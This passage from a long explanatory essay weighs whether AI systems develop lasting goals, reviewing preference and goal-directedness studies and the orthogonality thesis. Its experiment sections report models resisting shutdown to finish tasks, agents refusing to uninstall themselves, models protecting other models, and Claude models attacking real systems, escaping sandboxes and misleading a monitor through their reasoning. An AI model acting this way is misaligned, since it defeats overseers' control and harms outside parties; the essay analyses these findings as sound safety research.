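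This second argument fails to distinguish between several kinds of choice. Gwern's examples include attention, which selects the parts of the input a network uses, and methods for adjusting the speed of training. These choices make a network more capable without giving it any preference about the outside world. Modern language models use attention, including those trained only to predict. The same objection applies to Yudkowsky's argument that an oracle needs goals to decide how to think. The second argument is stronger for experiments and self-play, because fixed data may never contain what the system needs to learn.

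A tool can also recommend that people let it act on its own. *Tools want to become agents* gives the hypothetical example of asking a tool for the best plan a person could carry out with the resources they have. The AI is one of those resources, so the best plan may be to let it act. An accurate estimate of what works is enough to produce this answer, even if the tool has no wish to act.

Events have supported Gwern's view of the demand for agents. In October 2024, Cohen and colleagues described all the most advanced language models as reinforcement-learning agents kept close to a predictor. *If Anyone Builds It* argues that companies are trying to make their models act as agents because doing so makes business sense and users want it. Yudkowsky and Soares, who wrote the book, are hardly neutral, but porby had already conceded most of this in 2023. He accepted that more agency helps with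 many tasks, and that a strong optimiser will beat a weak one for anyone who can work out how to aim it.

His narrower forecast was that companies would avoid optimising hard for badly specified targets. The sale of agents is consistent with that, since an agent can follow instructions closely and stop when told, but it undermines any plan that relies on developers leaving predictors as they are. Gwern accepts that regulation and fear of rare disasters could slow the change, although he expects the pressure to remain.

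Demand for agents also doesn't show that a highly capable system without goals is impossible to build. Companies may add reinforcement learning because it makes a predictor more useful, even if the predictor would have been highly capable without it. Gwern's claim about intelligence is relevant to whether such a system can be built, because it implies that a pure predictor would be less capable than an agent. The agents on the market are a poor test of this claim because they began as predictors and then received further training. A fair test would compare them with a system trained only to predict, with as much data and computing power.

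## What experiments show about goals in trained models

Most experiments don't allow that comparison because they test assistants that have had both prediction training and reinforcement learning. Their results are also ambiguous. A model that acts as if it had a goal may have a lasting one that it pursues whatever the prompt says, or it may be carrying out a user's task or writing as a character who would have that goal. Only a lasting goal would show that a model isn't goal-agnostic in porby's sense. To find one, researchers have to change the task and the character and check whether the model still pursues the same goal.

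### Consistent preferences

A system with goals should rank outcomes consistently. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) looked for such a ranking in 23 language models. They wrote 500 short descriptions of events, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the right to own property. They repeatedly asked each model which of two events it would prefer, swapping the order of the options to cancel out any effect of position.

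If a model chose at random, its preferences would form a cycle in a quarter of all sets of three outcomes, like the ticket preferences in the money pump. In the largest models, this happened in less than 1% of sets.

Mazeika and colleagues also fitted a utility function to each model's choices. It gives each outcome an average utility μ and a spread σ, and predicts that the model will choose x over y with probability

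P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. If x has an average utility of 1, y has 0, and both have a spread of 1, the model should choose x about 76% of the time. The function fitted larger models better. Their ratings of gambles also came closer to the average utility of the possible results, as von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem requires.

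Larger models seemed to value some situations for what they lead to. Suppose one situation leads to a good result 70% of the time and another 20% of the time. If the good result is worth 1 and the bad one 0, the situations should be worth 0.7 and 0.2. In 20 such scenarios, larger models' ratings came closer to this pattern, and the pattern disappeared when the researchers made the probabilities unrealistic. When the researchers asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named the option they rated highest more than 60% of the time.

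Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, used a harder test. They took outcomes from the same list and wrote seven versions of each, ordered from least to most desirable. One such ladder might run from a barely working generator to an excellent one. They kept the 100 ladders whose order was not in doubt, then had the model choose between each version and each of 30 fixed statements, 20 times per pair. As the generator gets better, a model with coherent values should never become less likely to choose it over the same statement. Pairing each ladder with each statement gives 3,000 sequences, and the score is the share in which the model's rate of choosing the outcome never falls as the outcome improves.

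| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4-Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |

Models of every size in this family scored higher when they could reason before answering, but the largest model scored lower than the middle-sized one with or without reasoning. The average score was 59.5% across all 16 set-ups that Ajayi and colleagues tested.

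Both sets of results can be right, partly because a single reversal anywhere on a ladder counts as a failure. If each of the six steps went the right way independently and with the same probability, a score of 58.6% would require a probability of about 91.5% per step, and 74.3% would require about 95.2%. A sequence can also fail without containing a cycle. A model might choose the fourth version of the generator over some alternative 80% of the time and the fifth version only 75% of the time. This sequence fails, though the model usually prefers both versions to the alternative. Also, three outcomes drawn at random from a varied list tend to differ widely, whereas neighbouring versions on a ladder are nearly the same.

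The two findings about size also cover different ranges of models. Mazeika and colleagues compared models of widely varying ability, while the GPT-5.4 models are all recent and belong to one family. Ajayi and colleagues add that developers often train small models to copy larger ones, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of size.

The ladder score also has a weakness, because a sequence that never changes passes. With reasoning on, Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest score of any model, at 80.1%, but the smallest share of sequences with a clear upward trend, at 58%. Part of its high score may come from choosing the same option at every step.

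Both studies rely almost entirely on what models say they prefer, so neither shows a model pursuing anything. A predictor that always wrote as the same thoughtful assistant would also give fairly consistent answers. Ajayi and colleagues found the most consistency on questions about life and species, and much less on religion and personal freedom, where human writers disagree. That would fit a model reproducing opinions from its training data, although the religion and personal freedom categories had only four ladders between them. Researchers could test for lasting preferences by asking a model the same questions while it played very different people.

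### Using the abilities a model has

A model can state a preference and do little about it. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, measured how far models use their abilities to reach a goal someone gives them:

goal-directedness = (actual score − random score) / (score at full ability − random score)

Everitt and colleagues measure goal-directedness by how fully a model uses its skills toward a given goal, so any model that uses them fully scores 1, whether it is weak or strong. Suppose a model has to build the tallest tower it can from two blocks. Random choices give 15 cm on average, and full use of its skills would give 17 cm. If it builds 16.5 cm, it scores 0.75, because it gained 1.5 of the possible 2 cm over random choices. To estimate the result at full ability, the researchers tested each skill separately and simulated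 how the model would do if it used them all as well in the larger task as in those tests.

The blocks were 5 to 10 cm tall, and the model could measure them only with a tool whose typical error was 10% of the height. Averaging 25 measurements cuts that error to 2%. Every model took fewer measurements when it needed the heights for a tower than when measuring was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and continued without taking them.

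Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in spring 2025, and most did not make full use of their abilities. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest. The models ranked similarly across tasks, including a separate one in which a tower kept falling and the model could give up. This suggests that goal-directedness is a fairly stable trait of a model. Goal-directedness was also distinct from skill. GPT-4o was almost perfect at building a specified tower, but it did no better than other models when it also had to work out which tower to build.

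So these models' abilities did not come with an equal drive to use them. This is only weak evidence against Soares, because his claim is about projects that run for months and because the models were much less capable than today's. The prompt also supplied every goal, so the study measured how hard models pursue assigned tasks. Everitt and colleagues point out that training may have taught the models to keep answers short and finish quickly. If that is why the models did too little measuring, a lasting habit was competing with the assigned goal.

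### Systematic and random errors

A capable system that pursues the wrong goal should go wrong in much the same way each time. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, therefore gave models the same task at least 30 times and split their errors into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the average result is from the right one, and variance is how much the results differ from one another. Suppose two coding models each fail 40% of a program's tests. The first always fails the same tests, so its whole error of 0.4 is bias. The second fails every test 40% of the time, at random. If a pass counts as 1 and a failure as 0, its average result on each test is 0.6, so its squared bias is (1 − 0.6)² = 0.16 and its variance is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. Variance therefore makes up 60% of its error. Hägele and colleagues call this share the model's incoherence.

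Researchers measured how incoherent models' errors were on science and general-knowledge questions, coding tasks and questions about AI safety. The models included Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini and o4-mini. The longer a model reasoned or the more actions it took, the more incoherent its errors were. Harder questions take longer, but difficulty did not fully explain the result. When they split the answers to each question into a longer and a shorter half, the longer half was more incoherent even though about as many of its answers were right.

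Among Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion parameters, larger models made more consistent errors than smaller ones on easy questions but more random errors on the hardest questions. The trend on the hardest questions was noisy.

Another experiment more closely resembled a predictor imitating an agent. Hägele and colleagues trained small networks to predict the moves of a program that descends step by step to the lowest point of a curved surface, then let each network continue from its own moves. Larger networks had lower bias and variance, but bias fell faster, meaning that the networks learned where the program was heading sooner than they learned to stay on its path.

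Hägele and colleagues conclude that future AI failures are more likely to resemble industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. Their incoherence measure only partly supports this, because it is the share of a model's error that comes from variance. If a larger model cuts squared bias from 0.20 to 0.02 and variance from 0.20 to 0.10, incoherence rises from 50% to 83%. Yet the larger model is more reliable in both respects, and would be better at pursuing a goal, including a bad one.

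The tasks had clear right answers, and wrong answers would have done little to advance a hidden goal. Hägele and colleagues also believe that the training rewards matched what the developers wanted on these tasks. They expect bias to dominate as models improve if the rewards are wrong, because a better model would pursue the wrong target more accurately. The results are therefore evidence against lasting wrong goals in these models on ordinary benchmarks, but much weaker evidence about models trained on flawed rewards.

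They also argue on theoretical grounds that only an extremely small share of the ways a system could behave over time optimise a fixed objective, so a model is unlikely to become an optimiser without a lot of effort. Like the count of possible hidden goals, this rarity proves little by itself, and developers are making that effort when they reward models for completing long tasks.

### Before and after reinforcement learning

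porby's account predicts that a model trained only on text will have preferences that depend on context, and that reinforcement learning may make some of them permanent. The most direct test is to compare the same model before and after.

*Predicting vs. Acting* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2024) compared two open models, Llama 2 and OLMo, with versions of them tuned by reinforcement learning from human feedback. The tuned versions were worse at predicting text in all nine collections tested, which included encyclopedia articles, news and even conversations with chatbots. The researchers then trained both versions further on the text they had to predict. The tuned ones still did worse, so the gap was not just a change of style.

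The tuned models had become much better at predicting their own text. When continuing it, they gave the most likely next token an average probability of nearly 0.9, compared with less than 0.7 for the original models. Li and colleagues also collected 100 answers to each of 80 prompts. On average, the most common ten-word phrase appeared in about 60 of a tuned model's 100 answers, and common phrases tended to appear in the same order. The researchers suggest that an agent has to make its own future predictable to plan, while a predictor has to preserve all the uncertainty in what people write.

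This resembles janus's expectation that a network that wanted to predict well would steer towards text that is easy to predict. But the tuned models may not have wanted predictability. Under Korbak and colleagues' formula, rewarding high-scoring answers can by itself concentrate a predictor's output on a few phrases. Li and colleagues found that a tuned model's activations held more information about its next few words, but this could also be because those words were easier to predict.

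Reinforcement learning can make a model a better predictor. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) used it to train a model to predict how software would respond to commands, and the model's accuracy on records of command-line tasks rose from 69.9% to 78.3%. The model also began to work out the likely response to a command before running it, and to change its plan if the command looked likely to fail. What a model loses or gains therefore depends on what it is rewarded for, as porby suggested. But better prediction did not make this model less of an agent, because it used its predictions to act more effectively.

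In Ajayi and colleagues' one before-and-after pair, GLM-4.5 scored 10.1% on the ladder test after prediction training alone and 79.5% after further training. The two scores aren't comparable, so the increase isn't strong evidence that later training creates stable preferences. The researchers read the first version's exact probabilities, where a tiny dip counts as a reversal, but counted the second version's choices over 20 trials, where a tiny dip seldom shows. On a measure that tolerates small dips, the two versions scored almost the same (0.964 and 0.957 out of 1), so the general direction of preference was about equally clear in each.

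The evidence on self-preservation is mixed. In 2023, Perez and colleagues found that models trained with more reinforcement learning from human feedback more often said they would avoid being shut down, and that larger models expressed a stronger wish to keep their goals, as recounted in *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026). These were answers to questionnaires, and the 2026 paper warns that choosing to stay on in a test does not show that a model has survival as an objective.

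In *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, Alparslan (2026) tested saved versions of OLMo-3, an open model, for signs of instrumental goals, including self-preservation, gathering resources, deception and resistance to oversight. The versions came from different stages of reinforcement learning in which the rewards depended on things software can check, such as whether an answer is correct. The rate of these signs was 25.0% before reinforcement learning began, rose to 46.1% around step 200, and fell to 11.8% by the end. In a larger version with 32 billion parameters, the rate fell from 35.5% at the start to 22.4% at the end.

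The full record is evidence against a steady increase in instrumental goals during reinforcement learning, at least for this model and these rewards. Comparing only the first version with the one at step 200 would have led to the conclusion that reinforcement learning creates such goals. Alparslan advises caution about the exact rates because the judges who scored the answers agreed only moderately. The developers had also already trained the starting model on examples of good answers, so it was not a pure predictor. The experiment therefore shows what one kind of reinforcement learning added to an assistant, but it does not show what prediction training had produced.

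### Resisting shutdown during a task

*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) describes an experiment in which Schlatter and colleagues tested what models do when a shutdown would interrupt their work. The researchers gave thirteen leading models a list of maths problems to solve one at a time. Partway through, a message warned that asking for the next problem would run a script that shut the model down. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it still answered later problems. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted between 88% and 95% of the time.

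The researchers then told the models to comply with shutdown requests. Resistance fell to 2% in o3 and to zero in GPT-5, but only to 72% in Grok 4. It was still 67% when they told Grok 4 to comply even if this interrupted its task. It fell to 2% only when they said that shutdown took priority over any other instruction.

The models o3 and GPT-5 were probably trying to finish the maths. If they had valued survival for its own sake, a polite request should not have changed their behaviour so much. Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* examined the reasoning that Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote in the same setting and also concluded that the model was trying to complete what it took to be its main goal. It stopped resisting once the prompt gave shutdown priority.

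According to Thorstad, the DeepMind team also removed the resistance by telling the models they were being shut down because a more capable system would replace them. That explanation would probably not reassure a system that wanted to survive.

Thorstad cautions against drawing conclusions about catastrophe from the original experiment because it covered only one task, resistance in that task did no significant harm, and most of the resistance that survived clearer instructions came from Grok 4. These limits are fair, but the experiment does illustrate how an assigned task can give a model the instrumental goal of staying on. Grok 4's results also show that instructions do not always override that goal easily. Training that rewarded Grok 4 too strongly for finishing tasks could have caused this, but the experiment can't show whether it did.

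*SurvAIval* (2026), a later study of agents that use software tools over several rounds, found more varied reasons. In episodes where an agent tried to preserve itself or something else, it mentioned its own fate 37% of the time, the task 30% of the time and other people 19% of the time.

The agents' behaviour partly matched these reasons. When the researchers lowered the stakes, agents cited their own fate in 3% of all episodes instead of 10%, but still cited the task in 12%. Giving agents less autonomy halved how often they cited the task but did not change how often they cited their own fate. In another scenario, a user asked a coding agent to uninstall itself and delete its memory. The agent resisted in 10% of episodes, and in 54% if the memory held the only copy of a free clinic's notes. Agents also resisted at least as often when a budget cut threatened an ordinary tool (64%) as when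 it threatened the agent itself (51%).

Most of this resistance seems to protect a task or other people. The cases where agents cited their own fate are harder to explain that way, and could reflect either imitation of people or a lasting preference for survival. Imitation may also explain why some models protect each other. Fortune (2026) reported on a University of California study in which models acted to keep other models running, more so when they knew those models existed. The researchers suggested that the models might be repeating patterns from human writing, where people protect their friends and even strangers, or might have a general aversion to harming other agents. To separate imitation from a lasting preference, researchers could repeat the tests on a model trained only to predict, and have it play characters who care about survival and characters who don't.

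### Tasks pursued too far

In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models had broken into real computer systems during security exercises. According to the prompts, the model was in a simulation with no internet access, but a faulty set-up had left it connected. The incidents involved seven runs, each lasting roughly 10 to 34 hours.

In July, Anthropic attributed three of the incidents mainly to operational failures, because the models kept writing that their surroundings were simulated. Its later analysis found that the models themselves were reckless, continuing the task even when this could do harm, and that they interpreted evidence in ways that justified carrying on.

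In the most serious case, which involved Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic restarted the run from several points and changed the record to make it clearer that the systems were real. The model acknowledged possible harm more often but mostly carried on, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Fresh copies of Mythos 5 that saw the same evidence without the history of the task were much more likely to judge that the systems were real. So the model could recognise the signs, but being in the middle of the task seems to have affected how it read them.

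Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed the exercise allowed the attack. When Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often. An internal research model stopped as soon as it realised the systems were real, but continued in most re-runs.

Anthropic found no sign that the models had goals beyond the assigned exercise, coordinated with each other or tried to evade oversight. This is a company's assessment of its own products, and the evaluation group METR has agreed to investigate independently. On the evidence so far, the models were pursuing an assigned task and found another route when one was blocked, much as Soares describes. Because they had been given that task, the incidents don't support his further claim that training gives systems goals of their own.

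Recklessness can be a lasting trait of a model even when its task comes from the prompt. Anthropic built simulated versions of the exercise in which no permitted action could succeed. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of 150 runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. In coding tasks unrelated to security, Mythos 5 tried to escape its restricted environment in 59% of runs, and Mythos 5.1 never did. The software that ran these tests was designed to provoke bad behaviour, so the rates are a poor guide to ordinary use. The differences between models are more informative because they suggest that training can strengthen or weaken this trait.

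Anthropic suspects that the main cause is rewards that a model can earn by cheating. In a simulation based on an incident at another company, none of Anthropic's eight released models attacked an outside service, but a version of Claude Opus that it had deliberately trained to exploit flawed rewards did so in 38% of runs. This is some of the most direct evidence that the choice of rewards can change how far a model will go to complete a task.

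Opus 5's biased reasoning became less severe during reinforcement learning. On a scale from 1 to 10, where 10 is worst, its average score fell from about 4.4 early in that training to 1.7 near the end. Anthropic also found that adding training exercises aimed at good behaviour reduced the problem. Like the results for OLMo-3, these findings suggest that the effect depends on what developers reward, not just on how much reinforcement learning they use.

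The incidents also show that a model's own account can mislead. When Anthropic ran one of its monitoring systems on the record of the Mythos 5 incident, the monitor flagged about 1% of the model's actions. The figure rose to about 50% when Anthropic removed the model's written reasoning, which had led the monitor to treat nothing as real. The reasons that agents gave in *SurvAIval* and the reasoning that DeepMind's researchers read could mislead in the same way. The changes in behaviour after clearer shutdown instructions are stronger evidence, because they don't depend on the models' accounts of themselves.

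## Whether intelligence limits which goals a system can have

The models in these experiments mostly pursued goals that people had given them. Later systems might acquire lasting goals of their own. According to the orthogonality thesis, intelligence itself would not rule out cruel or pointless goals, so it would not be enough to make such systems safe. Bostrom (2012) argues in *The Superintelligent Will* that almost any level of intelligence could logically be combined with almost any final goal. For example, an agent of any intelligence could want only to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay or to calculate digits of pi forever.

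Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at predicting, planning and finding means to ends. He qualifies his claim that any level of intelligence can be combined with any goal with "more or less" because there are exceptions. A very simple system may lack the memory for a complicated goal, and an intelligent system with an urgent desire to be stupid may not stay intelligent for long. Armstrong's *General Purpose Intelligence* defends a slightly narrower thesis, which also excludes goals so complex that they would cripple the agent, such as one that would take five planets' worth of material to describe.

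The orthogonality thesis does not say that a capable system must have goals. Tarsney treats that as an open question. A predictor without goals could not be plotted on Bostrom's graph, so it would not be a counterexample to the thesis.

### Why almost any goal seems possible

The eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume noticed that writers on morality move from what is to what ought to be without explaining the step. Someone who sees the sun shining can infer that it will be warm outside, but this gives them a reason to go out only if they want to be warm. Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis*, an entry in an online AI alignment reference, uses this gap to explain how a clever machine could care only about paperclips. The machine has to estimate how many paperclips each plan would produce and search for plans that produce more. These are factual questions, which it can answer without judging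 whether paperclips are worth making.

Wanting paperclips for their own sake need not make a machine stupid. If aliens offered people a million dollars for every paperclip, people would have no special trouble planning how to make a lot of them, and they would still remember to eat. A machine that wanted paperclips for their own sake could use the same reasoning. *Orthogonality*, from the companion website to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, makes this point with tiny titanium cubes and adds that the machine could do brilliantly in an ethics exam. It would know which actions people consider good, but it would choose the ones it expected to produce the most cubes.

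Intelligence limits a system's predictions more than its goals. Another page on that website, *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, points out that two excellent predictors will tend to agree because there is only one world to predict, while two systems that are excellent at steering events may steer towards different outcomes. So a capable system's forecasts are much easier to guess in advance than its goals, if it has any.

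Hume also held that beliefs alone cannot move anyone to act. If he was right, learning moral facts would never be enough to change a machine's behaviour. Bostrom thinks the thesis holds even if Hume was wrong. A strong enough desire might outweigh any motivation that came from the system's beliefs, or the system might become extremely intelligent without acquiring beliefs that would motivate it. It might even work so differently from a human mind that it had nothing we would recognise as beliefs and desires.

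Armstrong argues that anyone who denies the thesis must believe there is some goal G that no efficient system could pursue. A society would then fail to build such a system even with a million years, vast resources and every reason to do so. Neither reward training nor evolution could produce one. The society itself could not pursue G effectively, which conflicts with what we know about people, who will work hard at almost anything for money or under threat.

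He also describes how to build such a system from two parts. One is intelligent and has the goal of surviving. The other, which need not be clever, checks whether events are moving towards G and threatens to erase the first if they are not. The combination pursues G, whatever G is.

In another of his constructions, engineers start with an oracle that accurately answers questions about the results of different actions. They connect it to a less intelligent agent with goal G, which asks about each action it is considering and takes the one that best serves G. Together, the two act as a superintelligent agent with that goal. Anyone who thinks a superhuman predictor without goals is possible therefore has a reason to accept the orthogonality thesis too, because people could connect the predictor to an agent with almost any goal, just as they could change the instruction in the footbridge program's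 file.

The construction may overstate what the pair could do. The weaker agent chooses the questions, so it could miss a plan it never thinks to ask about. It could ask the oracle which questions to ask, but then the oracle would be doing more of the planning. If Gwern is right that agents learn more by choosing their own data and experiments, an agent with the goal built in might outperform the pair.

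### Three claims under one name

People use the word "orthogonality" for at least three different claims:

- Possibility: an agent could combine almost any level of intelligence with almost any goal.
- Ease: apart from the difficulty of the goal itself, an intelligent agent is about equally easy to build with any goal.
- Independence: among the systems people build, intelligence and goals are uncorrelated.

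Two properties can be correlated in practice even when any combination of them is possible. For example, a factory can paint a car of any size any colour for about the same cost. But if people who buy large cars prefer black, size and colour will be correlated among the cars on the road.

Arbital calls the first claim the weak form of the thesis and the second the strong form. Jessica Taylor, in *The Obliqueness Thesis*, interprets the strong form in terms of the length of the program needed to write an agent down:

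length(agent) ≈ length(intelligence) + length(goal) + constant

If an agent's intelligence takes a billion bits and its goal takes a thousand, the whole agent should take about a billion and one thousand bits. A goal that needed another hundred million bits of machinery to keep the agent from abandoning it would break this rule. Some goals can still be harder than others under the rule. Arbital's example of an impossible goal is to have both an even and an odd number of apples on a table at the same time, which nobody could do even if paid to.

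An agent that is simple to specify may still be hard to produce with a particular training method. *Orthogonality* says that any given way of growing an AI will make some preferences easier to instil than others. Yudkowsky and Soares expect today's training to favour complex, weird preferences that nobody intended. Bostrom, writing before modern language models, expected simple goals such as counting sand to be easier to build than human-like ones. They disagree about which goals are easier to instil, but none claims that all are equally easy.

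*A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a post on a forum for effective altruists, argues that people wrongly slide from the first claim to the third. In a small poll, 14 of 16 respondents took the orthogonality thesis to imply little or no relationship between intelligence and goals. When the author reworded the question, 10 of 13 chose answers about what is theoretically possible, though a comment on the second poll may have influenced them. The post also gives a reason to expect a correlation: nearly all developers want AI that suits people, so most advanced systems will suit people if such systems are not much harder to build than others.

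The argument that AI agents may be dangerous needs only the claim that a highly intelligent system can have bad goals, plus a separate premise that alignment is difficult. If that claim is true, nobody can infer good goals from high intelligence alone. The claim does not establish how likely bad goals are, which depends on how developers train their systems and how well they can check the results.

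### Could a clever system reason its way to good goals?

Moral realists believe that some things are right or wrong regardless of what anyone thinks. Some expect a superintelligence to discover moral facts much as it would discover mathematical ones, and then to act on them. They doubt that a machine could master moral philosophy and never question a goal like making as many paperclips as possible.

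Bostrom discusses a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit. A man cares about his pleasures and pains in the ordinary way, except that he is indifferent to anything he will feel on a future Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over the mildest pain on any other day. Parfit considers this irrational. Bostrom replies that the man could still be excellent at planning, so he need not be unintelligent in the thesis's sense.

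The reply is stronger for a machine that pursues paperclips than for a man who doesn't care about pain on future Tuesdays. Suppose the man has a mildly painful injection booked for Wednesday. On Monday he would pay $1 to replace it with a painful operation on Tuesday, and on Tuesday, when he starts to care about the pain, he would pay another $1 to change back. He would have the same injection but $2 less, so by his own standards he has a reason to change this preference or stop himself from acting on it. A machine that pursues paperclips equally on every day of the week would not lose money this way. Reasoning can therefore give a system grounds to revise inconsistent goals, but some terrible goals are consistent.

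One form of moral realism contradicts the thesis, because it holds that anyone who understands what is right must feel moved to do it. Its supporters could say that a paperclip machine does not truly understand morality, however well it predicts moral arguments. Arbital answers that the choice of words makes no practical difference, because a machine able to build structures around stars would be just as powerful if philosophers refused to call it intelligent. Other forms of realism are compatible with the thesis, since moral facts could exist without motivating every mind that learns them.

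A machine could question its goal and still keep it. In an example from Arbital, Gandhi is offered a pill that would make him want to kill people. He refuses because he can foresee that more people would die if he took it. A paperclip maximiser could similarly refuse to become kinder because it foresees that fewer paperclips would be made. Whether or not rationality requires agents to protect their goals, the example shows that an agent has to judge a change to its goal by some standard, and that standard may be the goal itself.

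Language models may be more open to moral argument than an arbitrary mind, because they have learned from human writing. Bostrom allows that a system made from a human template could inherit human motives, though he had copies of human brains in mind. An assistant that had absorbed people's concern for fairness might apply it more widely when someone pointed out an inconsistency. That response would come from its training rather than from intelligence in general, and training on human writing could also pass on vanity and a taste for revenge.

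Armstrong also doubts that all superintelligences would converge on a few goals. The convergence view implies that designers will all fail to prevent this, even if they have other goals, know about the convergence and do everything they can to stop it. He adds that if designers tend to miss their targets, accidents could just as easily produce a wider range of goals. He admits that his argument is weaker against the more modest view that superintelligences cannot have some kinds of goals.

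### Values that shift as understanding grows

Taylor rejects both the strong form of the orthogonality thesis and the idea that all goals converge as intelligence increases. In her view, values and intelligence are oblique, like two lines that are neither at right angles nor parallel, so an agent's values tend to change as it becomes more intelligent.

One of Taylor's reasons is that an agent has to state its goals in terms of what it thinks exists. Suppose a system wants lighthouses on distant planets to flash at the same moment. Then it learns from the theory of relativity that observers moving at different speeds can disagree about whether two distant flashes were simultaneous. The old goal no longer describes a single state of the world, so the system has to replace it with something similar. It might define "the same moment" by the planets' average motion or by the motion of its own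 home. Taylor thinks there may be no satisfactory general rule for replacing goals in this way.

Some values require a certain level of understanding. An animal that cannot do mathematics will not value an elegant proof as a mathematician does. People who think hard about ethics often change what they say they value and how they act, as the philosopher Peter Singer has. It is hard to explain all of these changes as the result of new information about how to achieve an old goal.

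Taylor also argues that beliefs and values do not separate cleanly. Suppose one person thinks rain has a probability of 1/2 and cares equally about what happens on wet and dry days. A second thinks the probability is 2/3 but cares half as much about wet days as dry ones. When the first compares plans, wet and dry outcomes each get a weight of 1/2. For the second, wet outcomes get 2/3 × 1/2 = 1/3, and dry outcomes also get 1/3. Both people weight wet and dry outcomes equally, so they always choose the same plan, and nobody could tell from their choices who held which beliefs.

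Evidence might separate them later. If it rained on half of the next thousand days, the second person's estimate would fall towards 1/2 and their choices would change. But evidence cannot settle every belief. Taylor points to logical induction, a method for giving probabilities to mathematical statements, in which programs bet against each other and a theorem prover settles the bets. Some statements can be neither proved nor disproved. Their probabilities shift along the way to fit those of other statements, but may end up almost anywhere. She suspects that an advanced agent's values would likewise change with reflection but still depend on where they started.

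A commenter on Taylor's essay thinks an agent could still pursue any consistent goal that it states in terms that closely match reality. The paperclip machine, for example, could settle on a precise definition of a paperclip. Taylor's argument works better against the idea that engineers can choose a goal once and leave it unchanged while the system learns. That is discouraging for anyone who wants AI to keep present human values, and Taylor thinks aligning a superintelligence with those values is impossible.

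Nobody knows how large the effect is. Taylor roughly guesses that intelligence and values are 3 degrees apart, where 90 degrees would mean complete independence. The commenter suspects the angle is 60 degrees. Taylor says it is unclear what her figure measures.

### Goals that are easier to learn

Taylor has since made a more concrete objection based on reinforcement learning. Suppose engineers want a program to beat the video game Minecraft and reward it only when it wins. It will almost never win by accident, so it learns nothing. If they also reward it for exploring and gathering materials, it is much more likely to win, even though it now pursues things other than winning. With this kind of training, some goals lead to more capable systems than others.

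EleutherAI, a research group, ran into the problem on a much smaller task when it trained programs in a similar game. Its engineers wanted a program to explore and discover that breaking wood earned a reward. They knew of nobody who had made this work, so they added rewards for intermediate steps and locked some of the program's actions. Other projects first trained their programs to copy recorded play, or made the game easier.

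These results are evidence against the claim of ease for systems that learn only from rewards. They are weaker evidence about systems that start out as good predictors because, as porby pointed out, such systems succeed often enough to learn from rare rewards. Training a system toward a new goal may therefore get easier the more the system already knows.

*Orthogonality is expensive* argues that the ability to accept any goal is too inefficient to be the default, because specialised systems can reuse work on patterns that keep coming up. For example, a delivery company could store the best route from every street to its one depot and look up the answer instantly, whereas a program that can plan a route to any address has to do more work for each journey. Designs will differ in how they balance generality against efficiency, and a system built for one purpose may be more efficient because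 its goal shapes everything it learns.

### Competition between goals

*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, an essay from April 2026, accepts that a brilliant paperclip maximiser could exist and that intelligence does not bring human morality, but it denies that a goal like making paperclips would last. It argues that when systems improve themselves and compete, those that value intelligence and keeping their options open for their own sake will beat those that treat them as means to something trivial. The essay follows the philosopher Nick Land, who holds that this process leads to a drive to become more intelligent.

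A paperclip maximiser would have to preserve its idea of a paperclip whenever its understanding of physics changed, and it would have to resist changes to itself that might make it more adaptable. The essay calls this burden a tax. Even a small tax would matter if competition lasted long enough. If two populations of systems start at the same size and one grows 1% faster in each generation, it will be about 145 times as large as the other after 500 generations.

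But the paperclip maximiser might be at very little disadvantage, because it could postpone making paperclips and put all its resources into growth, as a system that valued growth for its own sake would. Arbital makes a similar point about curiosity: a machine that understands why research is useful will do research without enjoying it. The essay replies that this shows a system can take the right steps once, but leaves open whether its motives would remain stable in unexpected situations. That may be so, but a system that valued intelligence would have a translation problem too, since "intelligence" is at least as vague as "paperclip" and would also need a new definition as the system's concepts changed.

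Competition also does not always favour intelligence. One commenter notes that ants are enormously successful because they suit their surroundings, and suggests that huge numbers of simple, fast-changing programs might beat a few intelligent ones. The essay's author replies that ants do not compete with humans for control of the future, and that if they did, people could change the ants' environment faster than the ants could adapt.

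The essay takes especially seriously the objection that a system with a foolish goal might need to win only once. If it gained control early and suppressed all its rivals, selection between systems would end. The author replies that keeping control forever would require great intelligence. This is true, but needing to stay intelligent would not give the system a reason to stop wanting paperclips.

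The essay lists findings that would count against it, which makes it more useful than most arguments on this subject. Examples include capable models that keep their exact training targets through major changes in their concepts, and agents with narrow goals that regularly beat intelligence-seeking agents in complex environments. If the essay is right, the intelligence-seeking agents would win, but they would still have no particular reason to protect people. They would also differ from porby's goal-agnostic systems, which he expects to do badly in any competition for resources.

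### Does intelligence depend on having many values?

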